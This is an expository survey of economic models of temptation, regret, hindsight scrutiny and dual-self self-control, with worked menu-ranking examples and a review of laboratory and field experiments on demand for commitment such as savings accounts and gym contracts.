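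Kreps's student learns her taste before she picks a drink, so having a second drink on the menu can only help her. A second dish can hurt Sarver's diner, because she learns her taste after ordering and may regret not choosing the other dish. Regret doesn't change what she orders, because the dish with the highest expected utility also has the lowest expected regret.

Sarver's main axiom, Dominance, requires that if x is at least as good a commitment as y and x is already on the menu, adding y cannot make the menu better. A tempted person can violate it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, adding the sandwich improved the menu {salad, burger} because it offered a compromise, although the salad was the better commitment. A regretful diner has no craving and so needs no compromise, which means an observer who sees someone welcome such an option can reject Sarver's model. Conversely, if K is greater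 than one half, the diner ranks {beef, chicken} below both {beef} and {chicken}, which violates Set Betweenness and contradicts Stovall's formula for uncertain temptations.

It is consistent with the formula in which several temptations act at once. Let K = 1, so that the pair is worth 2. Suppose instead that the diner has commitment utilities of 3 for beef and 2.5 for chicken, and two temptations. The first has utility 2 for beef and 0.5 for chicken, and the second has 1 for beef and 2 for chicken. By the formula for simultaneous temptations, {beef, chicken} is again worth 6 − 2 − 2 = 2. She orders the beef, and resisting the chicken lowers her utility by 1. The same can be done for any regretful ranking with finitely many tastes, because Sarver's proof leaves only one positive taste, and Dekel and colleagues show that this is enough for their formula to apply. Both explanations also predict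 the same order, so what she eats can't show which is right either. Outside evidence might, such as whether she still wants the shorter menu when she will never find out what the other dish was like.

The strength of regret cannot be inferred separately from how someone ranks menus, either. A second diner might have a K twice as large, but have each of the two tastes above with probability one quarter and their average with probability one half. She has cause for regret half as often and minds it twice as much, so she ranks menus exactly as the first diner does. Sarver proves that only the combined effect of uncertainty and regret can be inferred from the ranking.

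Buturak and Evren (2017), in *Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, start from different evidence, the tendency to stick with a default option when the list of alternatives grows. Their decision maker computes regret for ordinary options as Sarver's does but expects none from keeping the default.

### Fear of hindsight

Other people can second-guess a decision. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, Cheung and Wang (2026) consider a physician who chooses a treatment based on test results and her own clinical judgment. Once the patient's condition is clear, someone may ask why she didn't choose the treatment that turned out to be best. Even if she had good reasons at the time, she may be unable to prove it.

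Here the options are acts, whose results depend on a state of the world such as the patient's type. The physician picks a menu of treatments, receives private information, chooses a treatment f, and then everyone learns the state. If the state is ω, her choice costs her K times the difference between the best result that anything on the menu would have given in ω and the result of f. Averaging over the information she might receive, the value of a menu is

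U(A) = (1 + K) × (expected utility of her best choices given her information) − K × (expected utility of the best choices in hindsight).

Cheung and Wang give an example with two equally likely types of patient.

| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

A diagnostic report is favourable half of the time. The chance of type 1 is 0.6 after a favourable report and 0.4 otherwise. With only the first two treatments available, the physician uses the established one after a favourable report and the standard one otherwise, for an expected utility of 6. Perfect hindsight would give 8, so the menu is worth 6 − 2K. If the experimental treatment is also available, she uses it after a favourable report, and her expected utility rises to 6.5. But perfect hindsight would then give 10, so the menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K. If K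 is greater than one third, she would rather not have the experimental treatment available, although it would help her patients on average.

Their main axiom, Conservatism, requires that adding an option never make a menu worse if, in every state, something already on the menu is at least as good. For example, adding a third treatment worth 5.8 for every patient to the first two raises the menu's value to 6.1 − 1.9K. The third treatment is not the best one for either type, so nobody can blame her for not choosing it, but it is the best choice after an unfavourable report.

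Scrutiny is easier than regret to distinguish from temptation, because an observer can see the states. If the burger is worse than the salad in every state, scrutiny gives a person no reason to remove it, so a strict preference for {salad} over {salad, burger} refutes the scrutiny model. In Sarver's regret model the states are private tastes, so an observer can always suppose a state in which the person would have enjoyed the burger more.

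Another ranking distinguishes scrutiny from Sarver's kind of regret. The established and standard treatments are each worth 5.5 on their own, so under Dominance, adding the standard treatment could not improve a menu containing only the established one. But the physician sees the report before she chooses, so she prefers to have both if K is below one quarter.

We cannot infer how harsh the scrutiny is from a ranking of menus. For example, a physician who has K = ½ and relies on the report ranks all menus the same way as one who has K = 1 but learns the patient's type for certain a quarter of the time. The second physician chooses better but faces a larger penalty for each mistake. Cheung and Wang prove that a ranking of menus determines only the smallest K that could explain it, together with the least private information.

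The missing evidence comes from the treatments that physicians later choose, which depend on their private information but not on scrutiny. Suppose both physicians can choose between the established treatment and one that is worth 8 for every patient. The first physician always chooses the one worth 8, because even after a favourable report the established treatment is worth only 6.4. The better-informed physician uses the established treatment on the one patient in eight whom she knows to be type 1. We can infer how much a physician knows from how often she chooses each treatment, and her ranking of menus then determines K.

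## Reading a utility over menus as two selves

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula describes one woman, who values {salad, burger} at 5 because resisting the burger costs her 5. Another way to describe her is as two selves, one of which wants the salad and the other the burger. Economists have found several conflicts of this kind that lead to the same ranking of menus. The selves settle the conflict differently in each, so she does not always eat the same lunch. (In some models of ambiguity, the two selves disagree about beliefs. Here they disagree about tastes.)

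### A patient self who pays to change an impulsive one

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) divide a person into one long-run self and a series of short-run selves, one for each period. All of them enjoy the same things in the present, but only the long-run self cares about the future. The short-run self makes every choice, but the long-run self can first change the short-run self's tastes for that period, at some loss of utility. The long-run self cannot bind itself to a plan for later periods, so it decides each period how much self-control to use.

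In this game, the long-run self first adjusts the short-run self's tastes, and the short-run self then takes the option it likes best. The long-run self can therefore obtain any option by making an adjustment that leads to it, and the cost of the least costly such adjustment is the cost of self-control. Under fairly mild conditions, such as self-control always being possible, the equilibria of the game are equivalent to the solutions of a single person's decision problem, in which that person maximises long-run utility minus the cost of self-control.

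Let s(x) be the immediate pleasure of option x, and let f(x) be its discounted value for the future. In the simplest version, self-control costs γ for each unit of pleasure that the short-run self gives up. The long-run self then values a menu by

U(A) = the maximum over x in A of [s(x) + f(x) − γ × (max s − s(x))],

where max s is the greatest immediate pleasure on the menu. This is the self-control formula with u = s + f and v = γs. For example, let γ be 1. If the salad gives no pleasure but has future benefits worth 10, while the burger gives a pleasure of 5 and does future harm worth 1, the commitment utilities are 10 and 4 and the temptation utilities are 0 and 5. The menu with both is worth 5, as before.

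This reading is narrower than the formula because only immediate pleasure can tempt, while Gul and Pesendorfer allow any u and v. The people who cross the street to avoid a beggar would fit only if they enjoyed giving at the time and regretted the expense later. The narrower reading gives Fudenberg and Levine a simple measure of welfare, because the long-run self's utility already includes the pleasures of every short-run self. They cite brain-imaging evidence that impulsive and planned behaviour involve different areas of the brain, but add that the two selves could equally be two subsystems of a single self.

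The model explains why commitment is easy in advance. A decision that affects only later options makes no difference to the current short-run self, so the long-run self needs almost no self-control to make it. Fudenberg and Levine apply this to a person who decides at the bank how much cash to carry and later spends it at a nightclub. The cash in her pocket acts as a menu, because it limits what she can buy. In a version with logarithmic utility, a discount factor of 0.9 and γ = 1, she saves about 82 per cent of her wealth each period if she has all of it at hand. With the bank, she carries only what she wants to spend and saves 90 per cent, as she would if self-control took no effort.

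If she unexpectedly wins a small sum at the nightclub, she spends all of it. She therefore judges a small bet against the money in her pocket, but a large one against her wealth. With $300 in her pocket and $300,000 in the bank, she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, yet accepts an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670. The economist Matthew Rabin had shown that this combination is a puzzle for expected utility, under which a risk-averse person who refuses the first bet at every level of wealth below $350,000 must also refuse the second when she has $340,000. But Fudenberg and Levine point out that a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a bank account would behave the same way, so this behaviour is not evidence for their pair of selves over a conflict between present and future selves.

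### The argument for convex costs

An experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin led Fudenberg and Levine to doubt that the cost is linear. Subjects memorised a two-digit or seven-digit number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Some saw the real desserts and others saw photographs. The table gives the share who chose cake.

| | Two digits to remember | Seven digits to remember |
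|---|---|---|
| Real desserts | 41% | 63% |
| Photographs | 42% | 45% |

Only the difference with real desserts was statistically significant. Remembering a longer number seems to make a vivid temptation harder to resist.

The simplest explanation within the model is that mental load raises γ. Fudenberg and Levine find this unsatisfactory. If memorising digits makes self-control harder because both use the same mental resource, then exercising self-control should also make further self-control harder. They prefer to write the cost of resisting as

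g(d + gap) − g(d),

where d is the mental load, the gap is the immediate pleasure that the short-run self gives up, and g is increasing and convex. Suppose that g(c) = c²/5 and the gap is 5. Without any load, resisting the burger costs 5, which is less than the 6 that the salad is worth over the burger, so she eats the salad. With a load of 1, resisting costs 36/5 − 1/5 = 7, and she eats the burger.

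The dessert experiment fits both explanations equally well. To separate them, an experimenter could serve the chosen dessert only with some probability, and otherwise serve nothing. If costs are linear, this changes nobody's choice. If they are convex, more people should choose the fruit as the probability falls, because halving the temptation cuts the cost of resisting it by more than half. Fudenberg and Levine derive this prediction but do not test it, and they base their case partly on other psychological evidence that self-control is a limited resource. As in Noor and Takeoka's model, convex costs are compatible with Set Betweenness but not with Independence.

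### Decisions a moment apart

The 2006 model is too sensitive to where one period ends and the next begins. Each short-run self cares only about its own period. Committing to a salad therefore takes no self-control if lunch falls in the next period, but is no easier than resisting a burger if lunch falls in the current one. This is true whether a period lasts a day or a minute.

Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, replace the myopic selves with "shorter-run" selves, which discount the future more steeply than the long-run self but do not ignore it. The cost of self-control now depends on the present value that the shorter-run self gives up. The cost of committing to resist a temptation therefore falls gradually as the temptation moves further into the future.

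This agrees with a study by Joel Myerson and Leonard Green, who asked people how much money now would be as good as $1,000 after various delays. The answers implied an annual interest rate of 132 per cent over the first week, 82 per cent over the rest of the first month, about 40 per cent over the rest of the first year, 26 per cent over the next two years and below 10 per cent after that. If the selves were completely myopic, the rate would drop once, after the first period, and then stay constant. The money was hypothetical, but Fudenberg and Levine mention later work with real payments that also found a gradual decline.

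A self that looks ahead can also be tempted when she chooses the menu. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, a person knows she will give in to temptation later, and her long-run self would rather she didn't. She still prefers the menu that contains the temptation, because committing would itself take too much self-control. If her shorter-run self discounted the future more steeply, she would commit. She is like Noor's dieter, who is already tempted by the burger when he books a table.

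Convex costs create a second problem with timing, because they let a delay of one second change a person's choices more than it should. Suppose again that g(c) = c²/5, and that a person faces two temptations, each of which is worth 5 to the shorter-run self and does 10 units of harm by the long-run self's standards. If they arrive a second apart, in different periods, she resists both, because resisting each one costs only 5. If they arrive together, resisting both costs 20, and so does giving in to both. Giving in to just one costs 15, made up of 10 for the harm and 5 for resisting the other, so she does that.

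Fudenberg and Levine solve this by adding a stock of willpower, which self-control uses up and time restores. Resisting one temptation leaves less willpower for the next, so two temptations in quick succession are about as hard to resist as two at once. A person can also resist a persistent temptation for a while and then give in, which could not happen in their earlier model if nothing else changed between periods. If willpower drains, recovers and yields benefits linearly, the stock does not affect her decisions. Nobody can observe the stock directly, and it has no natural units, so choices do not reveal which of these three processes is nonlinear.

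### A contest between a Planner and a Doer

Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self always gets what it wants if it exerts enough self-control. In Bénabou and Pycia's *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* (2002), two selves fight over the decision at noon, and either can win. The Doer cares only about v, while the Planner cares about u + v. Each puts effort into gaining control, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

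Let x be the option the Planner wants and y the option the Doer wants. In equilibrium, each self spends effort in proportion to what it would gain by winning. With the salad and the burger, the Doer would gain 5, while the Planner would gain only 10 − 9 = 1. The Doer therefore makes five sixths of the effort and wins five times in six. The two gains always add up to u(x) − u(y), which gives

probability of giving in = [v(y) − v(x)] / [u(x) − u(y)].

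By her morning standards, she loses u(x) − u(y) if she gives in. Multiplying this loss by its probability gives an expected loss of v(y) − v(x), which is the self-control cost in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. So if she values a menu in the morning by the expected commitment utility of what she will eat, she ranks menus as their formula does.

This result requires her to ignore the effort. In the example, the two selves exert a total effort of 5/6, and if she counted that as a loss, the menu would be worth about 4.2 instead of 5. Bénabou and Pycia leave it out because, on their interpretation, she cares in the morning only about what she will eat and its long-run consequences. They also use the contest to model cues by letting the Doer's effort count for more when the temptation is vivid. If the smell of frying makes it count double, the odds of giving in rise from 5:1 to 10:1, although the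 menu is the same.

The odds also depend on what else is on the menu, and adding a temptation can make her more likely to eat the salad. Consider a wrap with a commitment utility of 8 and a temptation utility of 1.8. From the menu {salad, wrap}, the Planner would gain 0.2 by winning and the Doer 1.8, so she eats the salad one time in ten. Adding the burger raises these gains to 1 and 5. She then eats the salad one time in six, because the Planner's gain has grown fivefold and the Doer's less than threefold.

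A simpler conflict has fixed odds. Chatterjee and Krishna (2009), in *A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation*, interpret the choice at noon as the work of an "alter ego" who appears at random. If the alter ego appears with probability π, the value of a menu is

U(A) = (1 − π) × max u + π × (u at the alter ego's choice).

With π = 5/6 and an alter ego who maximises v, {salad, burger} is again worth 5. Adding the sandwich, a useful compromise in the self-control formula, leaves the value at 5 here, because the woman still eats the salad when she is herself and the burger when she is not. As Dekel and Lipman note, an earlier version of the paper covered all of Gul and Pesendorfer's rankings, but only by letting the probability depend on the menu in a way that is hard to interpret.

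### Deriving the self-control formula from random indulgence

The Strotz agent that Dekel and Lipman constructed to match the self-control formula maximises v + tu at noon, where t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever is on the menu. The number t is the weight that her morning view has at noon. When t is 0, she simply takes the most tempting option, and when t is 1, she chooses as Gul and Pesendorfer's agent would. If x(t) is the option in A that maximises v + tu, then

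max (u + v) − max v = the integral, for t from 0 to 1, of u(x(t)).

The left side is the self-control formula. The right side is the average commitment utility of what she eats, which is how a Strotz agent who is unsure of her later tastes values the menu.

To derive the equation, let F(t) be the maximum of v(x) + tu(x) over the options in A. For each option, v(x) + tu(x) is a straight line in t that starts at height v(x) and has slope u(x). F follows whichever line is highest, so its slope at t is u(x(t)), except where lines cross. The integral of this slope from 0 to 1 is F(1) − F(0), which is the maximum of u + v minus the maximum of v. Economists use the same argument to analyse auctions, with t as a bidder's valuation of the item, u as the probability of getting it and v as the payment the bidder receives.

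With the salad and the burger, the two lines are 10t and 5 + 4t, which cross at t = 5/6. She eats the burger when t is below 5/6, where F has slope 4, and the salad when t is above 5/6, where F has slope 10. As t goes from 0 to 1, these slopes give a total rise of 4 × 5/6 + 10 × 1/6 = 5, which matches F's increase from 5 to 10.

Randomness also removes the sudden jumps in the ordinary Strotz model. When a one-in-a-million chance of a burger makes the plain rice slightly more tempting than the salad, she takes the rice only if t is below about one in 1.2 million. The value of {salad, rice} therefore falls by five millionths, instead of dropping from 10 to 4 as it does in the ordinary model.

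The menu {salad, wrap, burger} is worth 5 under three of these models, but what she eats from it differs.

| Model | Salad | Wrap | Burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly self-control | Always | Never | Never |
| Contest between Planner and Doer | 1 time in 6 | Never | 5 times in 6 |
| Random weight t | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 10 | 8 times in 10 |

All three models rank every menu in the same way, so no choice of restaurant can tell an observer which of them is right.

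### The general equivalence

The equation extends to people who are unsure what will tempt them, because it applies to each possible temptation separately. It therefore converts a random self-control formula (Stovall's formula with any probability distribution over temptations) into the formula for a random Strotz agent.

The converse needs a smoothness condition. Any noon taste has the form v + tu, where v is the direction of the temptation and t its intensity, with a lower t meaning a stronger temptation. Dekel and Lipman prove that a ranking fits the random self-control formula exactly when it fits a random Strotz agent for whom t has a lower semicontinuous density given each direction v (leaving aside directions with zero probability). A density is lower semicontinuous if, for every level, the set of t at which the density exceeds that level is open. Continuous densities qualify, and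 so do densities with countably many jumps if we choose suitable values at the jumps, which changes no probabilities. But t cannot take any single value with positive probability, so the condition excludes the ordinary Strotz agent.

The proof starts with the case where t is equally likely to be anywhere between two numbers a and b. By the same argument as before, the agent's ranking fits the self-control formula with temptation utility (v + au)/(b − a). For a more general density, Dekel and Lipman cut the area under its graph into thin horizontal layers. Each layer lies above one or more intervals, and t is equally likely to be anywhere within each interval. The ranking is therefore an average of self-control formulas.

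The same construction shows that random self-control formulas are not unique. Splitting the range of t in half gives a temptation utility of 2v for the lower half and 2v + u for the upper half, each with probability one half.

| Temptation utility | Salad | Burger | What she eats | Value of {salad, burger} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2v | 0 | 10 | Burger | 4 |
| 2v + u | 10 | 14 | Salad, at a cost of 4 | 6 |

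The average value is again 5, and every other menu also keeps its value. But this woman eats the burger half of the time, whereas the woman with the single temptation v never eats it. With finer splits of the range, the frequency approaches five sixths. Even an observer who was certain that exerting self-control lowers her utility could not work out from her ranking of menus how often she gives in.

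A random Strotz representation is unique, apart from the scales of the utilities, so the ranking of menus determines both u and the probability of each noon taste. This also makes people easier to compare. Suppose Ann and Beth are random Strotz agents with the same commitment utility. Two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for Ann to want to commit to an option whenever Beth does: the same directions tempt them with the same probabilities, and Ann's t tends to be lower for each direction. Uniqueness makes the model convenient, but it is not evidence that people really give in at random.

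Some models in which resistance gets harder as temptation grows also have a random counterpart. In Noor and Takeoka's menu-dependent model, the difficulty of resisting, ψ, increases with the strongest temptation on the menu. Lipman and Pesendorfer observed that an argument like Dekel and Lipman's applies, except that t now ranges from 0 to 1/ψ. A more tempting menu raises ψ and so reduces the weight on her morning view.

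### Adding the choices at noon

An observer can distinguish costly resistance from random indulgence if he knows both what a person chooses at noon and how she ranks menus. Suppose he records how often she orders each dish from {salad, burger}. One morning, he offers her a choice between that menu and a commitment to a lottery that uses those frequencies as probabilities. If she gives in at random and has no self-control costs, she is indifferent, because both options give her the same chances of the same meals. If she always orders the salad at a self-control cost of 5, she prefers the lottery, because it gives her the salad for certain, which is worth 10 to her, while the menu is worth 5.

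Dekel and Lipman prove a general version of this. If a random self-control agent and a random Strotz agent have the same commitment utility and choose identically from every menu, the self-control agent wants to commit whenever the Strotz agent does. The self-control agent also wants to commit in some cases where the Strotz agent does not, unless nothing ever tempts her. Lipman and Pesendorfer point out that if the two agents instead rank menus identically, the Strotz agent's choices at noon are worse by the standards of the morning, because her desire to commit comes entirely from expecting to give in. Choices at noon alone are not generally enough to tell the models apart, since both can predict the same random behaviour.

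The test assumes that she correctly predicts what she will do. A Strotz agent who expects to eat the burger every day, but eats it only half the time, would also prefer the lottery to the menu. An observer could mistake her pessimism for a cost of self-control.

### When the other self is another person

The person who chooses from the menu need not be the one who picked it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka, 2025) studies a principal who picks a menu of acts and leaves the final choice to an agent with different tastes, or a bias. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion in 2011 as a theory of how the principal should choose what the agent learns about the state before the agent decides.

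Telling the agent more can hurt the principal. Suppose the outcomes x, y and z are worth 1, −1 and 0 to the principal but 0, 1 and −1 to the agent. One act gives x in both of two equally likely states. The other gives y in the first state and z in the second. An uninformed agent expects 0 from either act, and the model breaks ties in the principal's favour, so she takes the first act and the principal gets 1. If she learns the state, she switches to the second act only in the first state. The principal then gets −1 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.

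In Higashi and colleagues' most general model, the principal can pay for information, which the agent also uses, and then pay again to influence the agent's tastes. A menu's value to him is

the expected utility, by his own standards, of what the agent chooses − the cost of the information − the expected cost of managing the agent's bias,

when he makes the best use of both. Paying to influence the agent's tastes is what Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self does to the short-run self.

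Two dominance axioms apply throughout. If one menu of constant acts leads to better choices than another whatever the agent's tastes, the principal must find it at least as good. If he would find one menu at least as good as another under every belief about the state, he must also find it at least as good now.

We can infer the costs from failures of Independence. Mixing two menus with the same single act lowers the stakes of the agent's choice, so informing or influencing her is worth less. If such mixing never changes the principal's ranking, and the other axioms hold, he behaves as if he could choose freely from a fixed set of information sources. If it does change the ranking, but Independence still holds for menus of constant acts, he behaves as if information were costly. Information is useless for choosing among constant acts, so if Independence fails there too, the failure in the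 model comes from the cost of managing the agent's bias.

Higashi and colleagues also show how to calculate the costs from the ranking. Suppose {salad, burger} is worth 5 to the principal. If the agent shared his tastes, she would choose the salad, which is worth 10 to him. Removing her bias must therefore cost at least 5, since otherwise he would remove it and the menu would be worth more than 5. Each menu of constant acts gives such a lower bound, and the highest of these bounds is the smallest cost of removing the bias that can explain the ranking. A similar calculation with menus whose results depend on the state gives the smallest cost of information that can explain it. The true costs could be higher without changing how the principal ranks any menu.

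In this setting, Higashi and colleagues take a preference for commitment as a sign that two people are involved, because a single person who gathers information for her own use is never worse off with more options. But a single person who expects to be tempted also wants commitment. For menus of constant acts, their general model is the same as one by Maximilian Mihm and Kemal Ozbek (2018), in which a single person gives up some utility to regulate his own tastes. A ranking of such menus therefore cannot show whether the agent is someone else or the principal himself at a later time.

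## What people's choices of menus show

A person's ranking of menus cannot show whether they resist temptation with effort or sometimes give in, so experimenters also need to know what people choose later. This is hard to find out outside the laboratory, because people who want to commit usually do, and nobody learns whether they would have given in.

### A good story during a dull task

In *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018), Séverine Toussaert avoids this problem by giving some subjects a menu they did not ask for. The 120 subjects, at New York University, each wrote down an incredible or strange thing that had happened to them, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. They then watched a four-digit number that changed every second, for up to an hour. At five random moments they had to type the last number they had seen, for $2 per correct answer.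 Anyone who read the winning story during the task gave up the payment for one of the five answers.

Before the task, subjects ranked three menus: no story, the story for certain, and a choice between the two. Half of the time, a subject got the choice regardless of her ranking. Otherwise she got a menu drawn at random, with better odds for the menus she had ranked higher. She therefore had a reason to rank honestly, but she might still face the story even if she had ranked no story first.

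There are 13 ways to rank three menus if ties are allowed, so subjects answering at random would produce each ranking 7.7 per cent of the time.

| Ranking | Usual interpretation | Share of subjects | Share after adjusting for willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story > choice > story | Tempted, expects to resist | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| No story > choice = story | Tempted, expects to give in | 2.5% | 2.5% |
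| No story = choice > story | Not tempted | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| Choice > no story > story | Wants flexibility | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Choice > story > no story | Wants flexibility | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| No story > story > choice | Expects to feel guilty | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Story > choice > no story | Tempted not to read | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Any other | | 13.3% | 15.0% |

In the first ranking, a subject who is indifferent between two menus loses nothing by putting one above the other. Toussaert therefore asked what subjects would offer to replace each menu with the one they had ranked above it. Some could offer up to 50 cents and others up to ten extra minutes of the task. The last column counts two menus as equal if the subject would offer nothing.

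The ranking in the first row is the one that reveals self-control. It is the most common ranking in the first set of figures and still three times as common as it would be by chance in the second. Only three subjects ranked the menus as an ordinary Strotz agent would.

Of the 43 subjects in the first row, 27 ended up with the choice, and one of those 27 read the story. Of the 60 other subjects who had the choice, 15 read it. With the adjusted rankings, 1 of the 16 first-row subjects who had the choice read the story, compared with 15 of the 71 others, a difference small enough to be chance.

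A person who gives in at random could also rank the menus this way, but only if she thinks she might read the story. Toussaert measured these beliefs indirectly, because paying people to predict their own behaviour gives them a reason to change it. Each subject guessed what someone with the same ranking would do, and earned $2 for a correct guess. Only one of the 43 guessed that this person would read the story. Among the 43, those who were curious about the story would pay 20 cents on average to avoid having the choice, and the rest would pay 7 cents. Those who thought they might read it would pay no more than those who were sure they wouldn't. This fits the self-control formula, in which how hard it is to resist depends on how tempting the story is.

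The payments are small enough to leave some doubt. They averaged 14 cents, which is also what someone with a 7 per cent chance of giving in would expect to lose on a $2 answer. Toussaert found that the payments were close, on average, to the subjects' expected losses. Payments and expected losses were not correlated across subjects, but with only 43 people she could not rule out a strong correlation.

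She also tested whether exercising self-control made people do worse at the task. Among subjects with no access to the story, 52 per cent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 per cent of those who had the choice. Part of this gap exists because subjects who preferred to commit were more productive anyway. Adjusting for that leaves a gap of 19 percentage points, which is only marginally significant.

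### Food and unwanted information

The experiment took less than two hours in a room with no other distractions, and Toussaert suggests that people may be worse at resisting or predicting temptation elsewhere. In her field study (2019, first circulated in 2016), participants in a weight-loss challenge ranked lunch reimbursements that covered different ranges of food. She reports that many wanted the unhealthy foods excluded, and that the distribution of rankings was similar to the one in the laboratory. But she did not observe what they ate, so the study cannot separate people who expected to resist from people who expected to give in and were right.

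Three foods can make seven menus, and a ranking of all seven can test more of the theory than a ranking of three. In *Temptation, Self-Control, and Consistency of Food Choices*, Sivashankar, Huseynov and Duke (2023) followed Toussaert's field design in a two-day online experiment with 141 American students. In their preliminary results, the students preferred two singleton menus to the others, one with only the healthiest food and one with only the unhealthiest. Temptation easily explains the first preference but not the second, which may come from people who dislike choosing or who answered carelessly.

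A larger study could help separate the two explanations for the dieter who finds two snacks worse than one. Merone, Suchy and Toussaert (2025), in *Multidimensional Temptation*, planned to recruit 400 Oxford students for a week of free college lunches. The meals would come in three categories: plant-based with few carbohydrates, plant-based with many, and meat or fish. Students would rank seven versions of the ordering website, each offering a different combination of these categories. Half would then get the full website regardless of their ranking, so the experimenters could compare rankings with orders. The design is meant to distinguish temptations that add up from temptations that occur at random. Only the first kind can make a pair of meals worse than either meal alone. The registration, last updated in February 2025, lists no results.

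Two other recent studies are consistent with the laboratory finding that many people who want to commit would have resisted temptation anyway. *Information and Temptation* (2023) offered people information that they would rather not have. Almost half ranked menus as if the information tempted them, but few of these people later went against their plans. Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, collected 3,666 lunch choices at a college canteen. They found no inconsistency over time in how healthy the meals were overall, and the people who took up commitment were those who exerted self-control.

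### What people will pay to commit

Most studies of commitment offer people a way to bind themselves and count how many accept, rather than asking them to rank menus. This makes the price of commitment important.

Casari (2009), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility in a time decision experiment*, studied why people reverse their choices between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. They may expect temptation, which gives them a reason to commit, or they may discount the future consistently but be uncertain about it, which gives them a reason to keep their options open. According to Lipman and Pesendorfer, 65 per cent of subjects chose $100 over a later $110 when the $100 was close, but preferred to wait for the $110 when both payments were further away. Of these, 61.5 per cent committed to the later payment when commitment was free, but only 17.9 per cent did so when it cost $2.

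In the working-paper version, Casari defines a preference for pre-commitment as willingness to pay for a smaller choice set. By that definition, about 12 per cent of all subjects both reversed their choices and had a clear preference for commitment. Committing cost $2, a fifth of what subjects stood to gain by waiting, so some of those who refused may have wanted to commit, but not enough to pay that much.

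Demand for commitment can disappear at much lower prices. Toussaert cites an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger on unpleasant work, in which 59 per cent of subjects chose commitment when it was free and almost nobody did at 25 cents. Those who chose it when it was free were more likely to put off work, so their choices did not reflect indifference alone. Dean and McNeill had people choose between menus of work contracts and found no preference for commitment.

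In the best-known field experiment, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date chosen by the client or until the balance reached an amount the client had chosen. The bank charged no fee for this commitment and paid the same 4 per cent interest as on an ordinary account. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28.4 per cent) accepted. (The survey by Lipman and Pesendorfer gives 28.8 per cent.) After twelve months, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to receive the offer than in the control group.

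Before the offer, Ashraf and colleagues had asked clients hypothetical questions about receiving money now or later. Women who were less patient about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. This is evidence that temptation contributed to demand, but it does not show how, because a woman who expected to spend her savings and one who expected to save them with difficulty would both have wanted the account. Clients were also asked to name a goal for the account, such as a fiesta or school fees, and Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that this labelling may explain some of the extra saving.

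Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's retirement plan, Save More Tomorrow, was more popular. Employees agreed to save part of their future pay rises, and Lipman and Pesendorfer report that 78 per cent of those offered the plan joined. But members could leave whenever they liked, so joining removed no options from their later menus. The plan's popularity is therefore weaker evidence that people want to commit themselves.

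### Contracts to exercise less

A person may accept a commitment for reasons unrelated to temptation. She may misjudge the offer, or feel that the experimenter expects her to say yes. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019; journal version 2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested for this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest.

Carrera and colleagues asked each participant to choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if she visited the gym often enough over the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so choosing it looks like a commitment to exercise. It was chosen by 64 per cent of participants when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16. The researchers then offered the same people $80 for visiting *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, depending on the target, and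 people who accepted a contract to go more often were also more likely to accept one to go less often.

Few people need help to avoid the gym, and nobody needs a commitment to go more often as well as one to go less. Carrera and colleagues checked whether participants had confused the two contracts or stopped paying attention, and found that neither explained the result. People who expected to exceed the limit were almost as likely to accept the contracts to go less often as people who rarely went anyway. The most plausible explanation is that many participants made errors in valuing the contracts. Random errors raise demand for commitment when true demand is low, because someone who has no use for a contract can only err by accepting it.

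Carrera and colleagues used a method that does not rely on contracts to measure how much people wanted to change their behaviour. If a member expects to go to the gym eight times, being paid an extra $1 per visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she would pay more than $8 for this bonus, she must value the additional visits it would get her to make. On average, participants valued an additional visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00, which suggests that they knew they had a self-control problem. But those who valued additional visits more were no more likely to accept a commitment contract.

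A second result is harder to reconcile with the usual interpretation of take-up. Some participants were told how often they had visited the gym in the past, and that members tend to overestimate their visits. They became more willing to pay for the bonus but less willing to accept contracts to exercise more. A contract with a penalty differs from a singleton menu because it leaves the tempting option available but makes it more expensive. Someone who realises that she may stay at home anyway has a good reason to refuse. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who accepted the contracts were worse off by $8 to $19 on average, depending on the target, partly because many missed the target and didn't receive the $80.

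### Sophistication and naivety

The models so far mostly assume that people know what they will do. Carrera and colleagues instead distinguish between how a person wants to behave later, how she expects to behave, and how she does behave. A person is sophisticated if she correctly expects what she will do, even if it is not what she wants. She is naive if she expects to behave better than she does, and fully naive if she expects to do exactly what she wants.

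An observer can measure naivety by comparing how a person values a menu with what she later chooses from it. Ahn, Iijima, Le Yaouanq and Sarver (2019) define naivety by this comparison in *Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. A sophisticated person is indifferent between a menu and a commitment to whatever she will choose from it. If her choices vary, the commitment is to a lottery that gives each option with the same frequency as she would choose it. A naive person likes the menu at least as much as this commitment, because she expects to choose something better.

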